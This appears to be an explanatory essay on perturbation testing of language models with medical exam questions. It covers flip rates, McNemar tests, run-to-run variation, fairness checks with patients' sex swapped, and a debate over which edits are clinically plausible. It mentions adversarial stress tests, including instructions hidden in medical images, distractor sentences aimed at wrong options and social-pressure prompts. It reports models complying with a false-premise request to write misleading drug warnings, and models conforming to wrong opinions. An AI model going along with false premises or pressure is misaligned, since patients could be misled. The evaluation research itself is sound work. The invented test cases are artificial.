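# Which changes to a medical question make a meaningful test of a language model's robustness and fairness

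## How a perturbation test works

A perturbation test checks whether a language model's answer to a medical question depends on the medical facts or on the wording. A researcher takes a question with a known correct answer, deliberately changes the text (the perturbation), gives the model both versions and compares the answers. An ordinary exam score cannot show this because it comes from only one wording of each question. Patients and clinicians word the same question in different ways, and the model's training data may include the exam's wording, a problem researchers call contamination.

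Here is a short invented case in the style of a licensing exam, in four versions.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | A 58-year-old man with hypertension started lisinopril six weeks ago and now has a dry cough. His chest X-ray is normal. Which drug should he take instead: enalapril, labetalol, losartan or ramipril? |
| Brand name | A 58-year-old man with hypertension started Zestril six weeks ago and now has a dry cough. His chest X-ray is normal. Which drug should he take instead: enalapril, labetalol, losartan or ramipril? |
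| Abbreviation | A 58-year-old man with HTN started lisinopril six weeks ago and now has a dry cough. His chest X-ray is normal. Which drug should he take instead: enalapril, labetalol, losartan or ramipril? |
| Sex changed | A 58-year-old woman with hypertension started lisinopril six weeks ago and now has a dry cough. Her chest X-ray is normal. Which drug should she take instead: enalapril, labetalol, losartan or ramipril? |

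The answer key, the answer the test counts as correct, is losartan in every row. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a class of blood-pressure drug that gives some patients a dry cough. Enalapril and ramipril are also ACE inhibitors and would probably cause the same cough. Losartan seldom does, and labetalol is not a usual first choice for a patient like this one. Zestril is a brand of lisinopril, and HTN is a clinical abbreviation for hypertension. Those two changes are meaning-preserving edits because they don't alter the clinical facts, and so don't alter the correct answer. The first and last rows form a counterfactual pair, two versions of a case that differ only in one attribute of the patient. If a model picks losartan for the man and labetalol for the woman, its answer has flipped.

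Changing the patient's sex keeps the answer key valid here only because the patient is 58. At 28, she might become pregnant, and losartan can injure a fetus, so the answer key would be debatable. A key shift occurs when an edit unintentionally undermines the answer key like this.

Most of the questions in published tests come from two public datasets. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, whose English part holds 12,723 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exams. The best program at the time got 36.7% of them right. *MedMCQA* (2022) introduced the dataset of the same name, which holds about 194,000 shorter questions on 21 subjects from Indian medical entrance exams and, according to *Medmarks* (2026), mock tests. The invented case above follows the MedQA pattern. A sample question in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical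 Knowledge* (2022) also concerns a man with hypertension and lists his drugs by their generic names: atenolol, lisinopril and atorvastatin.

### Edits that should change the answer

Suppose the woman in the last row is 28 and ten weeks pregnant. Losartan is now dangerous, and the correct answer becomes labetalol. The model should change its answer after this edit, so the edit needs a separate kind of test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced the CheckList testing scheme, borrowed the distinction between invariance tests and directional expectation tests from software engineering. In an invariance test, the edit preserves the correct answer, and the prediction should stay the same. In a directional expectation test, the edit changes the correct answer in a known way, and the prediction should change accordingly.

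Neither test is enough alone. A model that answers "losartan" whenever the words "dry cough" appear would give the same answer to all four versions in the table and get a perfect score on the invariance test. But it would also recommend losartan to the pregnant woman, because it ignores everything else about the patient.

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote questions in which a changed fact about the patient, such as age, pregnancy or kidney function, decides whether a drug-safety rule applies. Across 28 models, mean accuracy was 63.6% on questions with a fixed patient and 45.1% on questions built around such a change. They also scored 89 linked pairs of questions, giving credit only when a model got both right, so a model that never changes its answer gets no credit. The mean score on these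 pairs was 20.0%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 48.3%. Models often kept a warning after the fact that justified it no longer held, even when their written reasoning mentioned the change. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) describes a related failure, in which models mostly answered as before when the treatment in a question and its supporting evidence were replaced by something else, in some cases something toxic.

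Edits of this second kind are also hard to write. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which shares only its main title with the CheckList paper, reports an experiment in which six models had to make a small, medically plausible change that would shift the answer to a specified alternative. They succeeded in 228 of 900 attempts. The most common fault was a plausible change that was too weak to change the answer. This may be one reason most tests in the medical literature are invariance tests, where the researcher only has to keep the answer the same.

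### Lost questions and gained questions

The results below are invented for a hypothetical brand-name test with 378 questions. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) kept the same number of MedQA items for its own brand-name swaps.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before the edit** | 288 | 12 |
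| **Wrong before the edit** | 5 | 73 |

Accuracy falls from 300 out of 378 (79.4%) to 293 (77.5%), a drop of 1.9 points. The model misses 12 questions it had answered correctly and correctly answers 5 it had missed. Suppose also that it switches from one wrong option to another on 9 of the 73 questions in the last cell. Its answer then changes on 26 questions in total. The flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer differs between versions, is 6.9%.

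In real data too, models with the same flip rate can lose different amounts of accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), the small models Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 Nano both flipped on about 19.5% of items under the same kind of perturbation, but Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1 Nano lost 8. More of Qwen's flips were from one wrong answer to another. Papers also define flips differently. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), a study of arithmetic problems, counts a flip only when the model is right on the original and wrong on the variant. By that rule, the table above contains 12 flips instead of 26, so flip rates from different papers can be compared only after checking what each paper counted.

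The usual way to check whether a drop of 1.9 points is more than luck is a paired test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains how to use it to compare two programs. The test sets aside the 361 questions that the model got right both times or wrong both times, because they carry no information about a difference. That leaves 17. If the edit made no difference, each of the 17 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the chance of 5 or fewer gains would be 9,402 in 131,072, or 0.072. Doubling it, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.14, which means that an edit with no effect would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. By the customary threshold of 0.05, the researcher has not shown that brand names hurt this model,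 but 17 questions are also too few to show that they are harmless.

The size of the drop alone does not determine whether it is statistically significant. A drop of 1.9 points would have a p of about 0.016 if seven questions were lost and none gained, but about 0.48 if forty were lost and thirty-three gained. Pairing also makes the test more precise, because a hard question is hard in both versions. A test that treated the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would ignore this and return a p of about 0.54 for the table above.

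With current models, few questions are lost or gained. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which applies the exact McNemar test to comparisons with GPT-6 Sol on specialty exam questions, warns that a significant result can rest on a handful of items. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each option can partly address this shortage. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the probability of "yes" falling from 0.95 to 0.85, a real change that no flip rate registers. In the paper's simulations, measures based on probabilities detected effects far more often than flip rates did. However, the developers of some closed models do not release these probabilities, so counting lost and gained questions remains the usual method.

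### Asking the same question again

A language model often answers the same question differently when asked again, which the test described so far does not allow for. The model builds a reply piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from a weighted list, and a setting called temperature controls how readily it draws less likely pieces. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked small open models 1,273 MedQA questions ten times each, without edits, and called a model consistent on a question if it chose the same option at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.7, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B was consistent on only 60% of the questions, yet its accuracy averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs, because losses and gains cancelled out. A researcher who asked each question once before an edit and once after it would have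 recorded many changed answers and attributed them to the edit.

Larger models were more consistent. Three with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were consistent on 87% to 99% of questions, depending on temperature, but the questions came from a general-knowledge set, not MedQA. Some randomness remains even at temperature zero, which should remove it altogether. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), which reports repeated runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models on clinical notes, attributes the remaining variation to rounding in parallel arithmetic and to cloud services that send identical requests to different hardware. A single early difference can then change everything after it. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that the share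 of distinct outputs at temperature zero was about 24% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. These are differences in wording, and many would not change a multiple-choice answer.

To control for variation between runs, the researcher runs the original question several times, notes how often the answer changes with no edit, and attributes to the perturbation only the flips beyond that number. If two runs of the untouched 378 questions differed on 20 of them, only 6 of the 26 flips in the hypothetical test would be attributed to the edit. This control can still be too lenient. When Yang and colleagues re-examined a set of edits to patient messages, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 had no larger effect than an ordinary paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text.

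Repeated answers to the same question are not independent evidence. Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing best practices in large language model research*, reanalysed a study in which GPT-3.5 had judged 30 medical abstracts, each under 30 different university names, 250 times per combination. The original analysis treated the 225,000 verdicts as independent and found a small, highly significant preference for prestigious universities. But the repeats were so similar that 250 of them carried only about as much information as 1.45 independent observations. Correcting for this raised the p-value for top-tier against mid-tier universities from below 0.001 to 0.27. A paired test should therefore count each question once, for instance by taking the model's majority answer over several runs, and should add more questions before more repeats.

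### Robustness and fairness

*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) adopts a broad definition of robustness as a model's resilience to variations and perturbations in the environment where it operates. The review covered 274 records and found eight distinct concepts of robustness, including robustness to altered inputs, missing data, a shift to new patients or hospitals, and deliberate attack. Its search ended in March 2023, so it covers little work on language models. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) addresses these models and distinguishes reliability, the consistency of a model's outputs, from robustness, the ability to keep up performance when inputs or context change. Repeated runs of one question measure reliability, while a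 perturbation test measures robustness.

For a perturbation test, fairness means that two patients who differ only in an attribute irrelevant to the decision get the same answer. The same design applies. Suppose each case asks whether to refer the patient to a specialist, and 17 counterfactual pairs get unequal answers, with only the man referred in 12 and only the woman in 5. As in the brand-name example, p is about 0.14. The direction of the flips matters more here than their number, because flips split evenly between the sexes suggest that the model is unstable rather than biased. Yang and colleagues tested both sex swaps and paraphrases on the same 919 MedQA cases, chosen so that sex was clinically irrelevant. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 flipped its answer on 14.9% of cases after a sex swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase, a difference that chance could easily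 explain. A 70-billion-parameter model flipped on 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. The experiment covered only those two models.

Counterfactual pairs are a limited test of fairness. A model might treat the man and woman in each pair alike and still do badly on diseases that mostly affect women, and no swap would reveal this. Sex also sometimes ought to affect the answer, as with the patient of 28.

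Physicians therefore have to judge whether each edit leaves the answer key correct. Researchers often report the physicians' agreement as kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would give. Suppose two physicians each approve 90 of 100 edited questions and give the same verdict on 86. Two people approving 90% at random would agree on about 82, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22, which is low despite the 86% agreement. Hou and colleagues report that their reviewers at first agreed on the validity of 85.3% of items, but without a kappa, readers can't tell how much of that agreement was due to chance.

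Researchers who accept every step of this method still disagree about which edits are worth testing. The first question is whether the edit occurs in care. Patients do write "Zestril", but their sex doesn't change between one message and the next, and Chang and colleagues class a direct sex swap as clinically implausible. The second is whether the edit keeps the correct answer the same. Replacing "hypertension" with "HTN" does, while swapping the patient's sex does at 58 but may not at 28. The third is whether the edit exposes a failure that could hurt someone. If the model switches from losartan to labetalol, a man of 58 gets a second-best drug for his blood pressure. If it gives the same answer, losartan, after the patient has become pregnant, it could injure her child.

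## The view that any rewording which keeps the meaning is a fair test

The most permissive position is that any edit makes a fair test as long as it leaves the clinical facts unchanged. Losartan suits the man with the cough because of what ACE inhibitors do in the body, and rewording the question doesn't change that. Two texts that describe the same patient and ask the same thing therefore have the same correct answer, so if a model answers them differently, at least one answer is wrong. The tester can conclude this without knowing which answer is wrong or whether any patient would ever phrase the question that way.

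Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Same Question, Different Answers* that a model that gives conflicting answers to equivalent questions may be relying on surface patterns rather than understanding the meaning. The model may instead have the medical knowledge and only fail to recognise a word, such as "pyrexia" for fever, but the user still gets a wrong answer.

### Remembered phrasing

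Contamination is another reason to hold this view. If a model does well on MedQA or MedMCQA only because its training data contained the questions, rewording them should lower its score even though the medicine is the same.

*RetiJev* (2026), which describes small models that grade eye diseases from written notes, shows that a model can learn to rely on the wording of its training notes as well as their medical content. One pilot model, trained on notes in a single standard wording, graded 99.6% of new cases correctly in that wording, but only 83.0% when the notes were paraphrased and 78.1% when a different language model wrote the paraphrases. A second model, trained on the same cases with one paraphrase added for each, scored 99.5% and 97.4% on the two paraphrased sets.

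The evidence is less direct for general models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Accuracy fell by 7.0 points on average when the questions were reworded to refer to things indirectly. It fell by 19.8 points in law and in ethics, where the paper also found high contamination. But an indirect question may simply be harder, and the 100 questions were spread over six subjects, so there were few in each.

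Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested for memorized questions in newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus. They showed twelve models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the hidden question. The best model succeeded on 26.8% of questions. On average, models were 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct, though some questions may be easier both to answer and to guess. Every model answered between 55.9% and 71.0% of the questions correctly without being able to reconstruct them. Memorization probably raises these scores somewhat without accounting for most of them, so a drop in accuracy after rewording is only weak evidence of contamination.

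Faghih and colleagues often saw models fail a question in its original form and then answer a paraphrase correctly. If the models were relying on remembered phrasing, rewording should make them do worse, so this pattern looks more like instability than memory.

### Making the edits

The table shows the four usual kinds of edit to the opening of the invented case, which originally read "A 58-year-old man with hypertension started lisinopril six weeks ago and now has a dry cough."

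| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Synonym | A 58-year-old man with hypertension started lisinopril six weeks ago and now has a nonproductive cough. |
| Paraphrase | Six weeks after starting lisinopril, a 58-year-old man with hypertension has a dry cough. |
| Sentence structure | Lisinopril was started six weeks ago by a 58-year-old man with hypertension, who now has a dry cough. |
| Typing error | A 58-year-old man with hypertension started lisinopril six weeks ago and now has a dry cuogh. |

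To replace words with synonyms, a program first picks the words to change and then looks for substitutes. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings*, Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2021) replaced names of chemicals and diseases with their closest matches in a large collection of medical vocabularies. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, rewrite whole questions word by word and told it to preserve technical terms. Gallifant and colleagues swapped generic drug names for brand names, which is a special case of the same edit.

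Paraphrasing gives the language model more freedom, so the results need more checking. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write several versions of each question and discarded those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining version asked for the same information as the original, and another program checked that the two implied each other. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs agreed that both questions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

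To change sentence structure, Kostić and colleagues used a parser, a program that labels the grammatical parts of a sentence. Rules then determined which changes were possible (for example, a sentence needs an object before it can become passive), and the language model made one of them. Typing errors can be made without a language model. Araujo and colleagues replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters.

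A tester can also vary the number of errors, to distinguish a model that declines gradually from one that fails after only a few. Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, misspelled 10%, 30% or 50% of the text. They also replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of words with words that sound alike, and deleted 10%, 30% or 50%. Of these edits, only misspelling clearly keeps the meaning, as this view requires. A sound-alike can be a different word, such as "decease" for "disease", and a deletion removes information. In the paper's example, deletion shortens "scleral icterus", a yellowing of the eyes, to "scleral".

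### Scores after rewording

Joshi and colleagues tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older model trained on medical text. The table totals their results for each task.

| Task | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 6 | 37 | 53 | 12 |
| Disease category of medical abstracts | 13 | 58 | 34 | 3 |
| Questions about a clinical note | 19 | 18 | 17 | 0 |

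Scores held steady or improved in 151 of the 270 results, or 56%. The 270 results come from only 72 combinations of model, task, edit and dose, because the paper separately counts each of several scores computed from the same answers. The worst results have little to do with medicine, since 12 of the 15 collapses came from the tweets.

In the paper's results, counting each combination once, deletion did the most harm. Performance held steady or improved in only 8 of 24 combinations with deletions, compared with 15 of 24 with misspellings and 17 of 24 with sound-alikes. Deletions also caused all four collapses. Higher doses did more damage: on a scale from 0 to 1, the effect was about 0.10 between the original text and the lowest dose, and 0.27 between the original and the middle dose.

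Typing errors had even less effect in *BioPulse-QA* (Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues, 2026). Its questions are about drug labels, trial reports and guidelines published after the models' training data ended, so remembered phrasing is unlikely to explain any fall in score. Four models (GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B) answered questions about each of the three kinds of document, giving twelve comparisons. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score didn't change in eight comparisons and moved by 0.01 in two. In the other two it fell by 0.05 and 0.06, both times for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model.

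This is a large change from 2021. BioBERT, the most robust of the BERT models that Araujo and colleagues tested, scored 0.863 at finding disease names in one set of abstracts. Its score fell to 0.407 after keyboard errors and 0.366 after synonym swaps. Training on the swapped text raised the synonym score to 0.819, much as paraphrases later helped the eye-care model.

Paraphrasing the questions raised seven of the twelve *BioPulse-QA* scores, lowered four and left one unchanged, with relative changes from −14% (Llama on trial reports) to +23% (Gemini on guidelines). The average change was close to zero. Some of these changes may come from the scoring, which measures how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer. A reworded question can lead a model to give an equally correct answer in different words that overlap less with the reference.

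The largest drops in accuracy come from the synonym edits of Kostić and colleagues, who tested 23 models. On MMLU, average accuracy fell by 7.72 points after synonym replacement and by 1.64 after changes to sentence structure. They conclude that models depend more on particular words than on grammar. But the synonym edits also changed the answer options. In one psychology question, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", which is not the name of Maslow's theory. Capable models of very different sizes also lost similar amounts, with Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-120b both losing 9.7 points. Damaged questions would produce this pattern, because every capable model would get the same ones wrong.

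In the same paper's clinical test, AMEGA, models write free-text answers about 20 cases, so there are no answer options for rewording to damage. Another model marks the answers against guidelines. Synonym changes lowered scores by an average of 1.25 points out of 50, and sentence-structure changes lowered them by 0.54. The loss from synonyms was statistically significant for only 9 of the 23 models.

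Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reaches a much harsher conclusion, that small changes of phrasing can produce harmful outputs. The evidence is that the accuracy of two old models, GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, fell from 98–99% to 94–95% when edits changed the sentence structure of MedMCQA questions. These figures are unlikely to be the share of questions answered correctly, since the far newer models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored between 58% and 84% on MedMCQA. They closely match the paper's response rate, the share of replies counted as valid, which fell from 99.2% to 94.2% for GPT-3.5. The test used 100 questions, so a five-point fall is about five questions. If a model got five more questions wrong after the edits and no others changed, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.06.

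However, a model's average score can stay about the same while many of its answers change. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on general knowledge and mathematics. Accuracy typically moved by no more than 5 points, but the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), paraphrase had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four systems that read pathology slides, but it changed 8% to 23% of their answers.

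Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful medical test of this kind in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* They took 200 questions, half from MedQA, and made up to ten rewordings of each. Sixteen open models changed their answers on 7% to 17% of the rewordings, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers read each model's choice directly from its probabilities, so random variation between runs cannot explain the changes. Some of the changes came from compressing the models to save memory. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B changed 7% of its answers when compressed and 3% at full precision. No model had more than 8 billion parameters. Most models in the other rewording studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of late 2026 may change their answers less often.

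### Edits that nobody would write

A test that allows any edit that keeps the meaning also gives every failure the same weight. A model that fails to recognize the phrase "Ladder of necessities" loses the same mark as one that picks the wrong drug. Joshi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain a misspelling, but few people would send a message with errors in half of it. A hospital that sees only the average result across all these edits can't tell how often its own users would get a different answer, or whether any of them would be harmed.

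Supporters of broad testing reply that nobody knows in advance where a model will fail. Edits take almost no effort, so a tester can try thousands and look into the failures afterwards. Some evidence supports this. Alkaeed and colleagues cite a finding that people who used the CheckList scheme, which offers a menu of ready-made edits, found three times as many faults. In their own tests of many rewordings, recasting the question was among the most disruptive edits, while switching between active and passive voice did little. In *PSF-Med* (2026), which tested models on chest X-ray questions, plain synonyms were the least disruptive edit and changes near a negation were the most disruptive. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed their answers on 19.3% and 22.8% of items, though these were the 500 questions on which models had changed their answers most.

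Random edits even exposed a doubtful answer key. One abstract in the data of Joshi and colleagues concerns cancer of the gallbladder, which the key classes as a digestive disease. The model classed it as a neoplasm, or tumour, which is also true. When an edit altered important terms such as "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to "digestive disease", the answer in the key. Nobody would design a test to find this, and the higher score doesn't show that the model improved at medicine. A broad search with random edits is useful if someone then examines the results.

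### When a synonym changes the patient

This approach depends on the edits keeping the meaning, but near-synonyms in medicine often differ in ways that matter. "Chest discomfort" may be milder than "chest pain". "Findings consistent with pneumonia" is less certain than "pneumonia". Vitamin E is a family of compounds that includes alpha-tocopherol, yet the software that Araujo and colleagues used swapped one for the other. The synonym tool in Alkaeed's paper replaced "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope".

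Another of the 2021 swaps replaced "arrhythmia" with "heart conduction disorder". This did no harm in its original setting, where the task was to find disease names and both phrases are disease names. In a treatment question it could reverse the answer. Here is an invented one:

*A 62-year-old woman has hypertension, stable angina and an arrhythmia. Which drug should she start: amlodipine, hydralazine, hydrochlorothiazide or metoprolol?*

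The answer in the key is metoprolol, which lowers blood pressure, relieves angina and slows the heart in atrial fibrillation, the most common lasting arrhythmia. If the software makes its swap, she has "a heart conduction disorder". That suggests heart block, in which electrical signals cross the heart late or not at all. Metoprolol slows those signals further and could be dangerous. Amlodipine becomes the better choice because it treats both her blood pressure and her angina without slowing the signals.

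The new wording changes the correct answer from metoprolol to amlodipine, but the test still counts metoprolol as correct. It will therefore record a flip and a wrong answer for a model that takes the change into account and switches to amlodipine, while a model that ignores the change and stays with metoprolol will pass as robust.

Software that scores how similar two sentences are is a weak safeguard against rewordings that change the meaning. Alkaeed and colleagues note that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can receive a high similarity score. They kept a rewording only if at least two of three programs classified each version as implying the other, and 1,776 of their 2,000 rewordings passed. A clinician then rejected 15 more. By that one clinician's judgement, strict filtering leaves few bad edits, so the equivalence argument can work for paraphrases made this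 carefully. But the clinician's review took three weeks for 200 questions, so a test that needs such a review is no longer quick to make.

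## The view that only inputs seen in ordinary care should count

If a clinician has to check every reworded question, it makes sense to start with wordings that people actually use. Some researchers go further and argue that only such wordings show how a model will behave in care. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* uses false health claims and everyday descriptions of symptoms as perturbations because both commonly arise when people without clinical training consult a health AI.

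Chang and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in their May 2026 review. For each robustness test in the medical literature, they asked whether a practising clinician could plausibly pose the question the model received.

### What the reviewers counted

Chang and colleagues searched medical and technical databases and two preprint servers for studies from January 2023 to September 2025. Two board-certified physicians screened the 5,331 records that remained after duplicates were removed, read 75 articles in full and kept 33. Six of these date from 2024 and the rest from 2025, so the review covers none of the strongest models of late 2026.

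The same two physicians then coded each study as Yes, No or Mixed. They coded a study as Yes if a clinician could plausibly pose its question or task in routine communication or documentation, to support a decision. The input could contain wrong information, as real notes and patients' accounts sometimes do, but its purpose and form had to be realistic. They coded a study as No if its main test relied on deception, a form of input not used in clinical work, or an exchange unlikely to happen there. They coded 11 studies as Yes, 19 as No and 3 as Mixed.

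Having experts on the team did not guarantee a realistic test. Chang and colleagues count 19 studies with expert involvement, and only eight of them (42%) were plausible. According to their table, the experts in these 19 studies worked in the relevant field. Among the other 14 studies, some of which used clinicians from other fields or medical students, three (21%) were plausible. The difference may mean that relevant expertise helps, but with so few studies, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 28% of the time. Chang and colleagues add that many articles don't make clear how much the experts contributed. This matters because an expert who only grades the answers has no say in whether the questions are realistic.

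### Three reasons for a No

The reviewers sorted the 19 implausible studies by what was wrong with them and wrote rules for borderline cases. The table applies those rules to invented inputs about the man who developed a cough on lisinopril.

| Reason | Studies | Input that fails | Similar input that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misrepresentation | 15 | "Explain why enalapril is the right replacement." | "He says the clinic told him to switch to enalapril. Could he have misheard?" |
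| Attribute mutation | 1 | The same case with "man" changed to "woman" | "Correction: the patient is a woman. Reception entered the wrong sex." |
| Workflow violation | 3 | "His chest X-ray is", then the word MASK in square brackets | "Chest X-ray: not documented." |

Whether an input counts as intentional misrepresentation depends on its purpose. Both inputs in the first row contain the same mistake, the switch to enalapril. The one that fails pushes the model to defend the mistake, while in the one that passes, a clinician is trying to clear up something a patient may have misremembered. Instructions hidden inside a medical image also count as intentional misrepresentation.

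An attribute mutation changes a basic fact about the patient, such as sex, without a clinical reason. The change is acceptable if it appears as a correction or as an update in a coherent timeline.

The two inputs in the last row withhold the same fact in different forms. Clinicians write "not documented" when a result is missing, so a model will encounter that phrase in real records, and its answer shows how it handles missing information. Clinicians don't type the bracketed word, which comes from the training of older models such as BERT that learned by guessing hidden words. If a model gets that input wrong, the tester can't tell whether the missing X-ray or the strange symbol caused the error.

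### Small talk and social pressure

The reviewers' codes don't always fit these rules. Safrai, Azaria and colleagues (2024), in *Does small talk with a medical provider affect ChatGPT’s medical counsel?*, inserted a sentence of small talk after every sentence of a licensing-exam question. They had asked online workers to write these sentences as if talking to a friend, so that nothing in them would affect the diagnosis. One sentence was "The person biked to the park and watched the birds for an hour." Chang and colleagues coded the study as intentional misrepresentation, though a bicycle ride doesn't push the model towards any particular wrong answer.

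Small talk is also common in real consultations. Lee, Oh and You (2025), in *Consultation time and communication patterns in outpatient care*, analysed recordings of 510 visits to a Seoul hospital and classed 8.8% of doctors' utterances and 13.4% of patients' as social behaviour. In *Laughs and Jokes in Assisted Reproductive Technologies*, 72 of 75 fertility visits contained laughter or jokes, but these made up only 2.2% of the dialogue. But social talk was infrequent in the visits described in *An Evaluation of Patient-Physician Communication Style During Telemedicine Consultations*.

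Real patients do make small talk, but much less than in the test, where it made up half of the sentences. That would have been a better reason to question the study than deception. How much small talk reaches the model also depends on where its text comes from. A doctor typing a question would leave it out, but software that transcribes the whole visit, the use Safrai and colleagues had in mind, might include it.

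The charge of deception better fits *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took medical terms from the wrong answer options and had a model write them into irrelevant sentences, such as one giving the patient's zodiac sign as Cancer. They meant to imitate the noise of real visits, but these sentences are closer to a trap because they always point to a wrong option.

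The reviewers gave opposite codes to two studies of social pressure. They coded *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment* (Shoval, Gigi and colleagues, 2025) as plausible. It adapted Solomon Asch's classic psychology experiment, in which people went along with a group's wrong answer. They coded *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) as intentional misrepresentation. It added a sentence to MedQA questions saying, in one version, that most colleagues believed a wrong answer and, in another, that the patient was convinced of it.

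Part of the difference may lie in the wording, because the added sentences use the phrase "the correct answer", which is exam language that a colleague wouldn't use. But doctors hear mistaken opinions from colleagues and patients. The sentence about colleagues was also the most damaging of the seven that Schmidgall et al. tested, lowering performance by an average of 24.9% across six models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation. A reader who dismissed the study because of its code would overlook this result.

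Chang and colleagues define a misleading prompt as one that adds confusing or contradictory information within a clinically plausible scenario. Yet they coded five of the 16 studies they list as using such prompts as "No" for plausibility. If all five had passed, 16 of the 33 studies would count as plausible instead of 11. The article reports no kappa for the coding, so readers can't tell how often the two physicians disagreed before they settled on a code. Four of the review's five authors also wrote one of the 11 plausible studies. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the coding is partly subjective and call the three-level scale preliminary.

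A single code for a whole study also hides differences between its tests. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) swaps the patient's gender in only 100 of 800 texts and also tests hesitant wording, summaries and other changes, but the reviewers coded the entire study No because of the swap. Their example of a violation, "Please swap the gender in the following text", is an instruction to the program that made the edits. The models under test never received that instruction, only a case about a man or a woman, which is an ordinary input.

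### Brand names and abbreviations

The review contains little about brand names and abbreviations, two of the most common edits. None of its 33 studies seems to use either as its main perturbation, and the list doesn't include the brand-name test that Gallifant and colleagues published in 2024.

The closest study is *When helpfulness backfires*, in which Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a letter warning that a brand-name drug had new side effects and telling people to take the generic version instead. The request makes no sense, because the two are the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied all 50 times. But Chen and colleagues chose drugs whose two names the models could already match, so the experiment measured whether models go along with a false premise, not whether a change of name confuses them.

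The reviewers coded the study as intentional misrepresentation, which fits the letter. But Chen and colleagues point out that a patient who doesn't know Tylenol is acetaminophen might innocently ask why one is safer than the other. That question would pass the reviewers' rule for borderline cases, as would "Zestril" and "HTN", since clinicians write both.

### Rare inputs that do serious harm

A test limited to ordinary inputs could miss the most serious failures. Suppose a model answers a million messages. A common misspelling appears in 10% of them and shifts 1% of those answers to a second-best drug, so 1,000 patients get slightly worse treatment. A test of only common wordings would catch that error but miss a misplaced decimal point that appears in one message in 10,000 and leads the model to recommend a dangerous dose half the time, which puts 50 patients at serious risk.

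*MedDialBench* (2026), which tested how five models diagnose difficult patients, offers some support for this objection. Accuracy changed little when patients expressed themselves poorly but supplied the same information. It fell by 18.8 to 30.6 points, depending on the model, when patients fabricated information, which is presumably rarer than trouble finding the right words. However, a model that relies on an invented symptom may be reasoning well from false information, so some of the fall may reflect a key shift instead of poor judgement.

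A rare input can still be plausible. Chang and colleagues ask whether a clinician could send an input, not whether many do, so an input with a misplaced decimal point would count as plausible. Their criterion mainly excludes inputs that someone would have to design to fool the model, such as a scan with a hidden instruction.

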